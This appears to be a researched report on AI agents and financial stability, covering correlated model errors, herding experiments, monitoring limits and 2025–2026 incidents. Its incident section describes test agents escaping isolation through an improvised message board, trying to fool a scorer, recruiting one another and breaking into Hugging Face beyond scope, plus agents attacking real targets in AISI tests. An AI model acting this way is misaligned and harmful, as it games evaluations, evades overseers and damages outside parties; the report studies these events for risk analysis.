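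Ross and colleagues found no sign that two models from the same company act more alike than two from different companies, and conclude that buying from more suppliers doesn't address the main cause. That conclusion is stronger than their data support. Their seven models form only 21 overlapping pairs, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also compared different models from one company, whereas Begin and colleagues found a large gap between copies of one model and different models. Replacing identical copies with a mixture of models should still reduce the shared error, although a substantial part will remain.

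### When every trader reads the same commentary

Using different models gives little protection when agents share an input. In his August 2026 lecture slides, Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, expects most financial institutions to run the same few models and buy data from the same few vendors. Many agents also look up documents before they answer. Song notes in *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* that researchers have mostly treated agents' retrieval of the same documents as harmless.

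Ross and colleagues mathematically separate correlated error that comes from a model family from correlated error that comes from the environment all agents share. Mixing model families reduces only the first kind.

They then built a simulated market for one asset, in which AI traders traded alongside others who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the AI traders had accurate information, they improved the market. The larger their share of trading, the more closely the price followed the true value, because they all bought when the asset was cheap and sold when it was expensive.

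The result reversed when every AI trader received eight comments each round claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market of AI traders alone, the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

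The simulation was close to a worst case, because all eight comments agreed, appeared in every round, and included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. A real trader would usually see some conflicting reports. The results also only weakly support the idea in the paper's title. Sonnet, the most capable of the three models, traded in the wrong direction most often, but the misleading comments raised volatility less in its market than in the other two. Three models are too few to establish a trend.

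### Do AI agents follow the crowd?

Agents can make correlated errors without imitating one another. Economists often use "herding" more narrowly than supervisors do, to mean traders ignoring their own information to follow others. By that definition, AI agents have herded less than people.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) of the Federal Reserve System repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino. They replaced the original 32 finance professionals in London with four language models, all now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader sees the earlier trades and receives a private signal that is right 70% of the time, then buys, sells or stays out. A simulated market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

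In the first version of the game, following one's own signal is always the best choice. The AI agents did so in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for people. Rates for individual models ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3. When agents ignored their signal and made the same trade whichever signal they received, they always traded against the crowd.

In the second version, the market maker doesn't know whether there has been any news and adjusts the price too slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes profitable. The table shows how traders behaved in this version, including a group of agents that Hansen and Lee told when herding would be profitable.

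| Share of decisions | People | AI agents | AI agents told when herding pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows own signal | 51% | 97% | 19% |
| Trades on one signal, stays out on the other | 20% | 3% | 22% |
| Makes the same trade whatever the signal (a cascade) | 12% | 0% | 59% |
| Part of the cascades that follows the crowd | 6% | 0% | 47% |

The agents' independence came from a mistake. In a later version of the paper, Hansen and Lee (2026) describe a round in which four earlier traders had bought, one had sold and one had stayed out, and the price stood at 62. An agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated that the asset was worth 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, so it would buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one. It ignored what the other trades revealed. Three more buyers than sellers put the odds that the asset was worth 100 at about 11.5 to 1. A bad signal multiplies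 those odds by 3/7, which still leaves about 5 to 1 and an expected value of 83, so buying was right on either signal.

Telling the agents when to herd raised their average profit in this version from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Higher stakes alone had almost no effect, and the agents still followed their own signals 95% of the time when each unit was supposedly worth a million pounds. A general instruction to make money may therefore not produce herding, but a firm that tunes its agents on trading results has a reason to train them to herd.

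In experimental markets where people usually produce bubbles and crashes, most language models kept prices near the asset's true value, according to *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025). GPT-3.5, Mistral and Grok 2 inflated prices, but less than people typically do.

### Independent decisions on shared information

These results are compatible with the evidence on correlated errors, because the experiment gave each agent a separate signal. Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a Dallas Fed conference, asked what would count as private information for an AI agent in a real market, since almost everything it can read is public. Liu also notes in the slides, *AI and Financial Stability*, that the human results predate 2009.

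Suppose ten agents faithfully follow signals that are each right 70% of the time, and none copies another. All ten are wrong about six times in a million if their signals are independent, but 30% of the time if they all read the same signal. Following their signals prevented herding in the laboratory, but it would make the agents unanimous in a market where they share a news feed.

One of Hansen and Lee's variations shows how a flaw in a model can have the same effect. They relabelled the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and stated this clearly in the instructions. Even so, every agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way in every decision. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was unaffected, which suggests that newer models may not have this particular flaw. But a test with the usual colours would not have revealed the flaw in Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

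Agents may also follow opinions more readily than trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models copied analysts' ratings from the text they read. The survey found no study that measures herding among AI agents in live trading, although suitable statistics exist. One of them, which Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny developed for fund managers, compares the share of traders buying each stock with the share expected by chance. Brokers with many agentic accounts could calculate it from their own records.

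### How a shared model puts a floor under losses

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a large group of agents built on one foundation model. It is much more pessimistic than the herding experiment, which Seung Jung Lee also co-wrote. Nagaraj and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve System, but they write in their own names and call the work preliminary. All the model's parameters are illustrative, and fitting them to real data remains an open problem, so the model gives no estimate of how much real banks could lose.

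It starts from a formula that banks use for loans, in which the expected loss is the chance of default times the share of the debt lost times the amount owed. For an agent, Nagaraj and Lee replace this with

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where the blast radius is how much the agent can reach. For example, an agent that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying half of the $10 million it controls has an expected harm of $5,000 a year.

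A thousand such agents have an expected harm of $5 million a year. If they share a fault, as banks might share one supplier, the average stays the same, but instead of losses of about $5 million in a typical year, there are many years with no loss and then one with a loss of $5 billion.

Nagaraj and Lee measure this difference with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In the worst 1% of years in the example, independent failures cause an average loss of about $22,000 per agent with 1,000 agents and about $10,000 with 10,000 agents. With a shared fault, the average loss is $500,000 per agent, however many agents there are. Adding more agents on the same model spreads the ordinary failures more evenly but doesn't lower this $500,000 floor.

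Dividing the network into segments doesn't lower the floor either, because segments can stop an infection that travels from agent to agent, but a fault in the shared model is already present in every segment. According to Nagaraj and Lee, the only remedies are to prevent the harmful action or to end the dependence on one model. In the example, using ten models with unrelated faults would cut the loss from any one fault from $5 billion to $500 million, but would make a fault somewhere about ten times as likely. The measurements by Kim, Garg and colleagues and by Ross and colleagues give reason to doubt that faults in different models would be unrelated.

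### When agents defer to one another

The floor rises if agents treat other agents' behaviour as evidence. A simplified version of the argument uses the same arithmetic as price feedback in a crash. If a share *h* of agents would take a harmful action on their own, and each agent's chance of taking it rises by *d* times the share that already do, the final share is *h* / (1 − *d*). With *h* at 2%, the final share is 4% if *d* is 0.5 and 10% if *d* is 0.8. Nagaraj and Lee call the factor 1 / (1 − *d*) in such a system a social multiplier, and in their model it raises both the average harm and the floor.

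They add that if agents defer more under stress, all of them become more likely to fail together, even without a shared fault. It is not known whether they do. The agents in Hansen and Lee's experiment deferred too little, but they were not tested in a crisis, and explicit advice on when to herd changed their behaviour sharply.

Deference may also let a compromised agent spread an attack by persuading others with a plausible argument instead of exploiting a technical link. If persuasion alone has a reproduction number above 1, cutting the technical links will not contain the outbreak.

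### Why an attacker would choose the shared weakness

Unlike accidents, which happen at random, attackers can look for the place where a fault would do the most damage. Suppose it costs $10 million to find a reliable way of misleading a particular foundation model, and each agent built on it yields the attacker $20,000. The attack is profitable if more than 500 agents use the model. With 5,000 agents, it yields $100 million for the same cost. Nagaraj and Lee show that when the attacker's gain grows with the number of agents but the cost doesn't, the floor rises as more firms adopt the model, rather than staying constant as it did in the accident case.

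Some attacks scale across many agents more easily than others. Planting a news story takes about the same effort however many agents read it. Stealing from each firm's accounts may require separate work on each firm's logins and payment limits, so the effort would grow with the number of firms. Firms that share a model can therefore make it a less attractive target by keeping their other defences different from one another's.

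Better detection may redirect an attacker rather than stop the attack. The model assumes that an attacker has a fixed amount of effort, and predicts that if defenders become good at catching harm they can reverse, the attacker will shift that effort to harm they can't reverse. But an attacker who finds the remaining targets too difficult might give up instead.

Firms will spend too little on prevention, because each pays for all of its own precautions while part of the benefit goes to other firms that its agents might otherwise have harmed. In the model, the shortfall grows with the damage a firm's failure can do to the rest of the system. This is the usual economic argument for regulating pollution, and it doesn't depend on the more speculative parts of the theory.

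### What monitoring cannot undo

Monitors can share the blind spots of the agents they watch. When Kim, Garg and colleagues used one language model to grade others, it marked wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It therefore overrated weaker models, particularly those from its own company. Danielsson warns that if financial supervisors use the same models as banks, neither will see the risks those models miss, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In Nagaraj and Lee's theory, adding monitors with the same blind spot can't reduce the chance of missing a problem below a fixed level.

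Even a perfect monitor may be too late. Nagaraj and Lee divide harms into those that someone can reverse and those that nobody can, such as the release of confidential data. Suppose irreversible events occur at a constant rate *λ* per year. The chance of at least one within *t* years is

1 − *e*^(−*λt*).

At a rate *λ* of 1% a year, the chance of at least one event in ten years is about 9.5%. Monitoring that has no effect on *λ* doesn't change this chance, however quickly it detects each event. Prevention that halves *λ* lowers the chance to 4.9%. Nagaraj and Lee also argue that prevention lasts longer, because removing an agent's ability to take a dangerous action works against attackers of any skill, while detection has to improve whenever attackers do.

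The result on monitoring depends on two assumptions. The first is that a review cannot stop an irreversible action before it takes effect. The second, which Nagaraj and Lee call commit-exogeneity, is that the rate of irreversible events doesn't depend on anything the controls do while the agents are running. The result follows almost immediately from these assumptions, so the practical question is where they hold. They are realistic for an agent that can publish data or send an instant payment in a single step. They fail if a bank holds large payments for an hour and a monitor can cancel them during that hour, or if an alarm on one agent automatically suspends the payment rights of all agents on the same model.

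## What have AI agents already done in real computer networks?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers worldwide. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI had tried to cut them off from the internet and from one another. Logs preserve their messages and reasoning, so this is the best-documented case so far of a large group of agents causing harm outside a laboratory. In other incidents in 2025 and 2026, the agents cooperated less or human attackers were responsible.

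### How a test became an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and on a research model it had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. OpenAI switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own sealed environment and could fetch software only through an internal package store.

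Some of the tasks were impossible because the flaw did not give access to the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks, or 22%, that no model has ever solved. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked, so OpenAI had made the problem worse by training them to persist.

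*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how agents launched by OpenAI used the package store as an improvised message board. The investigators, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that on 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a request for ideas in the store, where other agents could read it. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

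Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and OpenAI's automatic scorer would have accepted it. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist. Some turned to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold records of earlier test runs, with clues about the scorer.

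On 10 July, one agent found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal internal files, and in the afternoon another agent ran commands on one of the company's machines. Less than 13 hours later, agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) reports that the campaign lasted about four and a half days and that agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face's systems.

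Both companies first concluded that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues examined the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60% mainly wanted information about the scorer, and only about 30% mainly wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. An AI model sorted these motives and the investigators had no time to check its work closely, so the agents' motives are much less certain than their actions, which the logs record.

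### How agents took up one another's goals

About 20% of the agents on the board were working on the attack when the first internal files came out. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack soon joined it. Common exposure explains part of this. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on the same research model and many had an impossible task, so they had similar reasons to want the same information. But the sudden rise also reflects contagion, because it came after one agent had posted a method that worked.

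Every agent on the board could read every message, and most readers already wanted what the messages offered. These are the two features that favour an outbreak in Wang and Saxena's formula. No attacker had planted an instruction, so a filter for prompt injection might not have flagged one agent asking another for help.

The agents also divided up the work. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. The coordinator appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents with little computing time left to risk failing their own tasks for the group. For example, an agent might submit its answer early and leave behind a script to report what the scorer did next. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated, then wrote in its reasoning: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

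That agent believed the scorer would disqualify it anyway, so it thought it had little to lose. Self-interest also explains more of the attack than loyalty does. Most of the 100 agents in the sample expected to find something useful for their own task, while only 21 mentioned helping other agents and 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent.

OpenAI traces the cooperation to training. It had taught its models to work together through an official tool and believes they carried the habit over to channels they created themselves. As early as 12 May, an agent in training left a note in the package store asking other agents for a missing file. During one of the research model's training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as passing on data, rose sharply. The training process had also rewarded some agents for succeeding by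 forbidden means.

### Would one agent have been enough?

OpenAI attributes the main chain of break-ins to a single instance of the research model, while Wijk and colleagues credit different agents with the first file disclosure and the first command. In either case, a lone agent might have been able to enter Hugging Face. But the agent that found the exposed logins was probably acting on another agent's request, and once it had posted them, hundreds of others could use them at the same time.

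Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, though they did not test this with isolated agents. The clearest example is the scripts that reported on the scorer after an agent had finished, since a lone agent would no longer be running to read the report. Cooperation also caused problems, as agents overwrote one another's files and acted on confident but wrong predictions. On 4 July, during an earlier round of testing, the agents had used the package store so heavily that it went offline, which alerted OpenAI's staff.

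The group depended on a few agents to organise the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July many agents stopped at once, including every main coordinator that the investigators had identified. Nobody has established why. Activity then fell sharply, a day before Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents. On 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found saved keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to the package store.

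### The damage, and why OpenAI noticed late

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, took internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) disclosed in July that the agents also used exposed logins to enter four accounts on four other services. They only read the contents of two accounts, and used the other two to store data or relay traffic.

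Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts. The agents had moved through its systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes, any day of the week. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model they could run themselves, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days.

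OpenAI had received warnings weeks earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June staff traced a monitoring alarm to agents that were using the package store to communicate while taking the ExploitGym test, but decided the test could continue. After the outage on 4 July, staff found that agents had taken control of the store. Staff rebuilt it, but the managers responsible for security incidents still did not understand that the agents were communicating through it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and shortly after midnight agents reached the internet again.

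On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. It began to suspect its own agents only three days later, nine days after they had entered Hugging Face. An alarm about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own network led to this discovery. Without that attack, OpenAI might have taken even longer to make the connection.

OpenAI says its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. However, a monitor that catches a known incident is easier to build than one that catches the next incident. An alarm alone would also not have been enough, since staff had investigated one in June and let the test continue.

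### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later the same month. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), covers 122 attempts by agents at two hacking challenges between 25 and 28 July. In 10 of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*. The attacks failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

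According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Institute quickly declared an incident and ended the tests. OpenAI, by contrast, had let its test continue after the alarm in June. The Institute is less sure why the agents took these actions, and names five factors that may have contributed.

It is unclear whether cooperation made a difference. Wijk and colleagues cite the Institute's August report as describing another case in which agents improvised a message board. But agents took unsanctioned action in only 10 of the 122 attempts, whereas hundreds of agents joined in at OpenAI.

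Anthropic found four more incidents in its own records, all from hacking tests built by one outside partner. Anthropic says Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Claude may have believed that its targets were not real.

### Agents working for people

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says a small number of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation.

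Anthropic had an unusual view of this campaign because the attackers' requests passed through its own service, so it could see what they asked for and what Claude did in response. The link to the Chinese state is an inference, and the share of work done by the AI depends on how one counts, because the people who chose the targets and approved the theft made few decisions, but the operation depended on them. Some outside security researchers also objected that Anthropic had not published technical traces that others could check. Claude was unreliable, sometimes reporting logins that didn't work or presenting public information as a secret discovery.

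The attackers ran several instances of Claude in groups and divided the work among them, which made the campaign faster. The operators set these agents' goals, whereas OpenAI's agents recruited one another. Since the targets were separate organisations, one agent could probably have attacked them in turn, though more slowly. A later case also suggests that large attacks do not need a swarm. *Mexican Government Multi-Agency AI-Assisted Breach (Gambit Security, Feb 2026)* describes one person who used two AI services to attack nine Mexican government bodies over about seven weeks, work that would previously have taken a team.

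Ransomware attackers lock or steal data and demand money for it. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig attributed one such attack to an AI agent acting alone. Deepwatch, another security company, describes JADEPUFFER, a campaign from early July, as "agentic ransomware". It may be the same case.

The hardest part of such a claim to prove is that the agent acted alone. Records on a victim's computers can show that commands arrived very quickly and changed sensibly after each error, which suggests an agent sent them. They usually cannot show who launched the agent, who chose the victim or who expected to collect the ransom. Hugging Face had the same difficulty with its own logs. On 16 July it correctly concluded that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but it suspected an attacker using a model stripped of its safeguards, when the break-in actually came from another company's test.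 If Sysdig is right, a single agent carried out the ransomware attack without help from other agents.

### Ordinary security failures or something new?

Many security specialists see little new in the methods. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the operator's speed and autonomy are new but the remedies are old, such as isolating the machines that run code and limiting what each login can do. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* puts more blame on OpenAI's failure to monitor its agents and prepare for unauthorised actions. The warnings that OpenAI's staff received in May, June and July support this criticism.

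Test design also contributed. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks. The Institute deliberately gave them internet access and did not tell them what they were forbidden to do online, which Pinsent Masons lists among the Institute's five factors. After the breach, OpenAI reran ExploitGym with the software and standing instructions that its customers' agents use. In preliminary results, the agents' tendency to break into other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. Stripped-down tests may therefore greatly overstate how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

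One counterargument is that poor security explains how the agents got out but not why they attacked. *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), from the US think tank CNAS, stresses that no human directed the intrusion and that the models acted against their operators' intent. The agents' own reasoning supports this. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Many others recognised that the attack was out of scope, but few refused to take part. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the breach a major warning shot. The Institute said that its own incident points to "a shift in the risk landscape", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

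The two views differ most on how to prevent a repeat. Better isolation would probably have stopped both companies' agents from reaching outsiders, so the security specialists are right about these cases. But isolation is less practical for agents doing real work than for agents being tested. A bank's payment agent needs logins and network connections to be useful, so the bank has to rely more on the agent respecting limits that it could technically break, and the agents at OpenAI mostly ignored limits they understood.

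### No spread from firm to firm

None of these incidents spread through a chain of firms. The attackers in the espionage campaign chose each of their roughly 30 targets, and Anthropic did not report that one victim's systems had infected another's. OpenAI's agents got deep into one company's systems and entered a few accounts elsewhere. No payment system or market stopped working, although within weeks Andrew Bailey warned the G20 about cyber risk from advanced AI.

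Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. But the worm copied itself. OpenAI's agents ran scripts on Hugging Face's machines, but their number grew because OpenAI launched more of them, so a worm's reproduction number has no clear counterpart in this case. The agents did spread a plan, but only to other agents that OpenAI was already running.

The most plausible route to many firms was through Hugging Face, which supplies models and software to developers at thousands of companies. One altered file could have reached all of them. The agents proposed a change to a private code repository, but it never became part of the product. They also placed a doctored software image in OpenAI's package store, though OpenAI found no sign that any other program had run it. Infecting Hugging Face's customers would have done little for the agents, which were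 trying to get a better test score, but a criminal or hostile state with the same access could have gained a great deal from it.

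## How could a cyber failure involving AI agents threaten the financial system?

A cyberattack on one bank usually affects only that bank. To become a financial crisis, the disruption would have to reach several firms at once, hold up payments, leave firms short of cash and frighten people into moving their money. Each of these has happened separately, but no cyberattack has caused all of them together. AI agents mainly affect the early stages, because they find and exploit software flaws quickly and cheaply. They have less effect on the later stages, where cash reserves and central bank lending have stopped past failures from spreading.

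### From a software flaw to a loss of confidence

Banks run much of the same software and rent computing from the same few cloud companies, so one flaw can expose many of them. The flaw may be somewhere a bank can't easily see, such as in a free software library that one of its suppliers uses. Two delays usually prevent harm at this stage by allowing time to fix the flaw before attackers can use it. A researcher who finds a serious flaw normally tells the software's maker privately and often waits as long as 90 days before publishing it, so that the maker can release a fix, or patch. Attackers have then needed more time to write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of the flaw. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) describes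 these delays as buffers that banks rely on.

Attackers need more than a working exploit to bring down several banks, because each bank has its own network, logins and monitoring. They have also needed skilled people to adapt an attack to each target. A bank that spots an intruder can disconnect the affected machines while other banks carry on. Banks that share a supplier lose much of this protection, because a break-in or precautionary shutdown at the supplier affects all its customers.

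If several banks do go down, payments are disrupted next. A bank that can receive payments but not send them collects money that other banks were counting on. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in 2020 that if one of the five most active US banks could not send payments for a day, the shortfall would affect 38% of the network on average. The estimate excludes any help from the central bank. Payment systems also have backup sites and can stay open late. When the Bank of England's own settlement system failed for about nine hours in October 2014, the Bank extended its hours into the evening and settled all of that day's payments.

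A longer delay can leave even a healthy firm short of cash. In November 2023, ransomware hit the US brokerage arm of ICBC, China's largest bank. The brokerage could not settle its trades in US government bonds normally and owed $9 billion to BNY Mellon, the bank that handled the settlement, until its parent put in money. A firm whose parent can't cover the shortfall can borrow from the central bank. The Federal Reserve lent the Bank of New York more than $20 billion overnight in 1985 after a software failure at the bank.

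Both rescues worked because it was clear what the firms owned and owed. A central bank can lend cash but can't restore lost records, so an attack that destroyed or falsified a bank's accounts would be much harder to contain. In his August 2026 letter to the G20, quoted by Muncaster, Andrew Bailey therefore stresses the ability to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", meaning empty machines.

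The last stage of such a failure is a loss of confidence. Most households have deposit insurance and little reason to withdraw their savings if they expect their bank's app to work again the next day. They grow more doubtful the longer an outage lasts and the more banks it affects. The EU's financial supervisors warned that disruption lasting several days, or hitting several institutions at once, could spread to the wider financial system and the economy, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026). Loss of confidence can also spread between firms that have no technical link. Liz Oakes, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said in a speech that a single breach could lead to a broader loss of confidence in the system's resilience.

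### The CrowdStrike outage, July 2024

CrowdStrike is a US company whose software watches customers' computers for signs of attack. On 19 July 2024 it sent out a faulty update that made Windows machines crash, and many crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimates that the update had by then disabled about 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The ESRB describes the outage as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost Fortune 500 companies alone more than $5 billion.

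The incident disrupted banks but did not cause a crisis. Some bank staff could not log in, customers of Capitec in South Africa lost service for several hours, and the London Stock Exchange's news service stopped publishing company announcements. The large stock exchanges and the main payment systems kept operating, so the disruption did not reach the point where payments pile up and firms run short of cash.

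Several things limited the damage. Many of the systems that hold bank accounts and settle payments don't run on Windows, so the update never reached them. CrowdStrike identified the cause within hours and said publicly that the outage was not an attack. Nobody had stolen or altered any data, so each bank still had correct balances once its machines restarted. The repair was slow but simple, and the weekend gave staff two days to work on it.

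An attacker could remove most of these advantages by choosing a busy day, targeting settlement systems, altering records and hiding the cause. The CrowdStrike outage shows how widely one supplier's mistake can cause disruption, but it is weak evidence that the financial system would withstand a deliberate attack of the same size.

The outage also began with a security update that went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, so a faulty one should hit fewer customers. But the last customers to receive an update stay unprotected for longer, which matters more as attackers get faster.

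### What AI agents change

The UK's AI Security Institute measures agents' hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, while the newest models of spring 2026 completed every step, according to the ESRB. In another of the Institute's tests, GPT-5.5 worked out how an unfamiliar program functioned in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert took about 12 hours, according to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*.

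The Bank cautioned that such results don't prove that models can reliably attack well-defended targets, because the simulated networks had no defenders. It finished that report on 26 June, and about two weeks later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company with working defences. The break-in weakens the Bank's caution, although the agents were helped by logins that users had left exposed, and a large bank should be a harder target.

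Agents also shorten the time firms have to patch a flaw before attackers exploit it. Suppose that every 14 days, half of the firms still exposed to a flaw install the patch. If attackers need 28 days to write an exploit, a quarter of the firms are still exposed when the attacks begin. If agents write the exploit in six hours, 99% are exposed. To reduce the exposed share to a quarter by then, half of the remaining firms would have to patch every three hours.

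These numbers are illustrative, but the ESRB describes a change in speed of similar size. In a passage quoted by Pinsent Masons, it says that writing exploits used to take experts days or weeks and now takes minutes or hours. The patch itself can help attackers, since comparing the new version of a program with the old one shows where the flaw was. The ESRB warns of "unpatchable" periods, in which attackers can find the flaw this way faster than a bank can test and install the patch. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports a similar warning from November.

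More frequent attacks would be dangerous even if the victims shared no supplier. The ESRB observes that financial stability relies on successful attacks being rare and seldom overlapping. If unrelated attacks put each of two banks out of action on one day in 1,000, both are down together on one day in a million. If attacks become ten times as frequent, each bank is down on one day in 100 and both are down together on one day in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often as before. Three banks would be down together a thousand times as often.

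A shortage of skilled hackers has so far kept such overlapping outages rare. Agents ease that shortage. In 2025, attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with people making only a few of the decisions. An attacker who targets a weakness that the victims share can do even more damage, because the attack is designed to make their outages coincide.

### Old systems and the strain of patching

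After finding a flaw, a bank's staff have to rule out a false alarm, judge how serious the flaw is, trace which systems contain it, and then prepare, test and install a fix. The Bank of England notes that delays from manual steps are more dangerous when attackers move faster. Large banks still depend on decades-old systems, some of which their makers no longer patch. In August 2026, the EU's supervisors also singled out these legacy systems as unable to keep pace, according to PostTrade 360's *ESAs press financial firms to get ahead of frontier AI's cyber risks*.

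Patching an old system in a hurry can cause the outage that the patch was supposed to prevent. In June 2012, staff at the Royal Bank of Scotland upgraded the software that updated customers' accounts overnight. When they noticed problems, they removed the upgrade without first testing the effects of removing it. More than 6.5 million customers had trouble using their accounts, some for weeks, and regulators later fined the bank £56 million.

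A small risk per patch adds up. If each urgent patch has a 1 in 500 chance of causing a serious outage, a bank that installs five a month has an 11% chance of at least one such outage in a year. At 26 a month, or 312 a year, the chance rises to 1 − 0.998³¹², or about 46%. These rates reflect a jump at Palo Alto Networks, a US security company whose monthly update usually covers fewer than five publicly recorded flaws. In May 2026 it covered 26, most of them found by AI. The comparison somewhat overstates the strain on banks, because a supplier can combine many fixes into one update that a bank tests and installs as a whole.

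Banks stay exposed to a known flaw while they test its patch thoroughly. If they fix only the worst flaws, an attacker may be able to combine several lesser ones. Acting quickly during an attack can also cause harm, since an automatic response that cuts off an intruder within seconds may cut off customers too.

This strain could become systemic even without an attack. In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told the chair of the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee that having to fix a large enough flow of flaws could cause errors and outages across connected systems. The danger is greatest when a flaw in a common product forces many banks to make the same change in the same week, because their suppliers' engineers could not help all of them at once.

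### What the authorities warned about

On 7 July 2026 the ESRB formally warned that new frontier AI models are a source of systemic risk. It singled out the protection of payment and settlement systems, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). The ESRB (2026) also argued that defensive work by single firms would not be enough, because no bank can fix a supplier or software library it doesn't control. The European Central Bank gave 110 lenders until the end of October to produce action plans, as OODA Loop's *Top banking watchdogs issue stark warning over AI-driven cyber attacks* reported.

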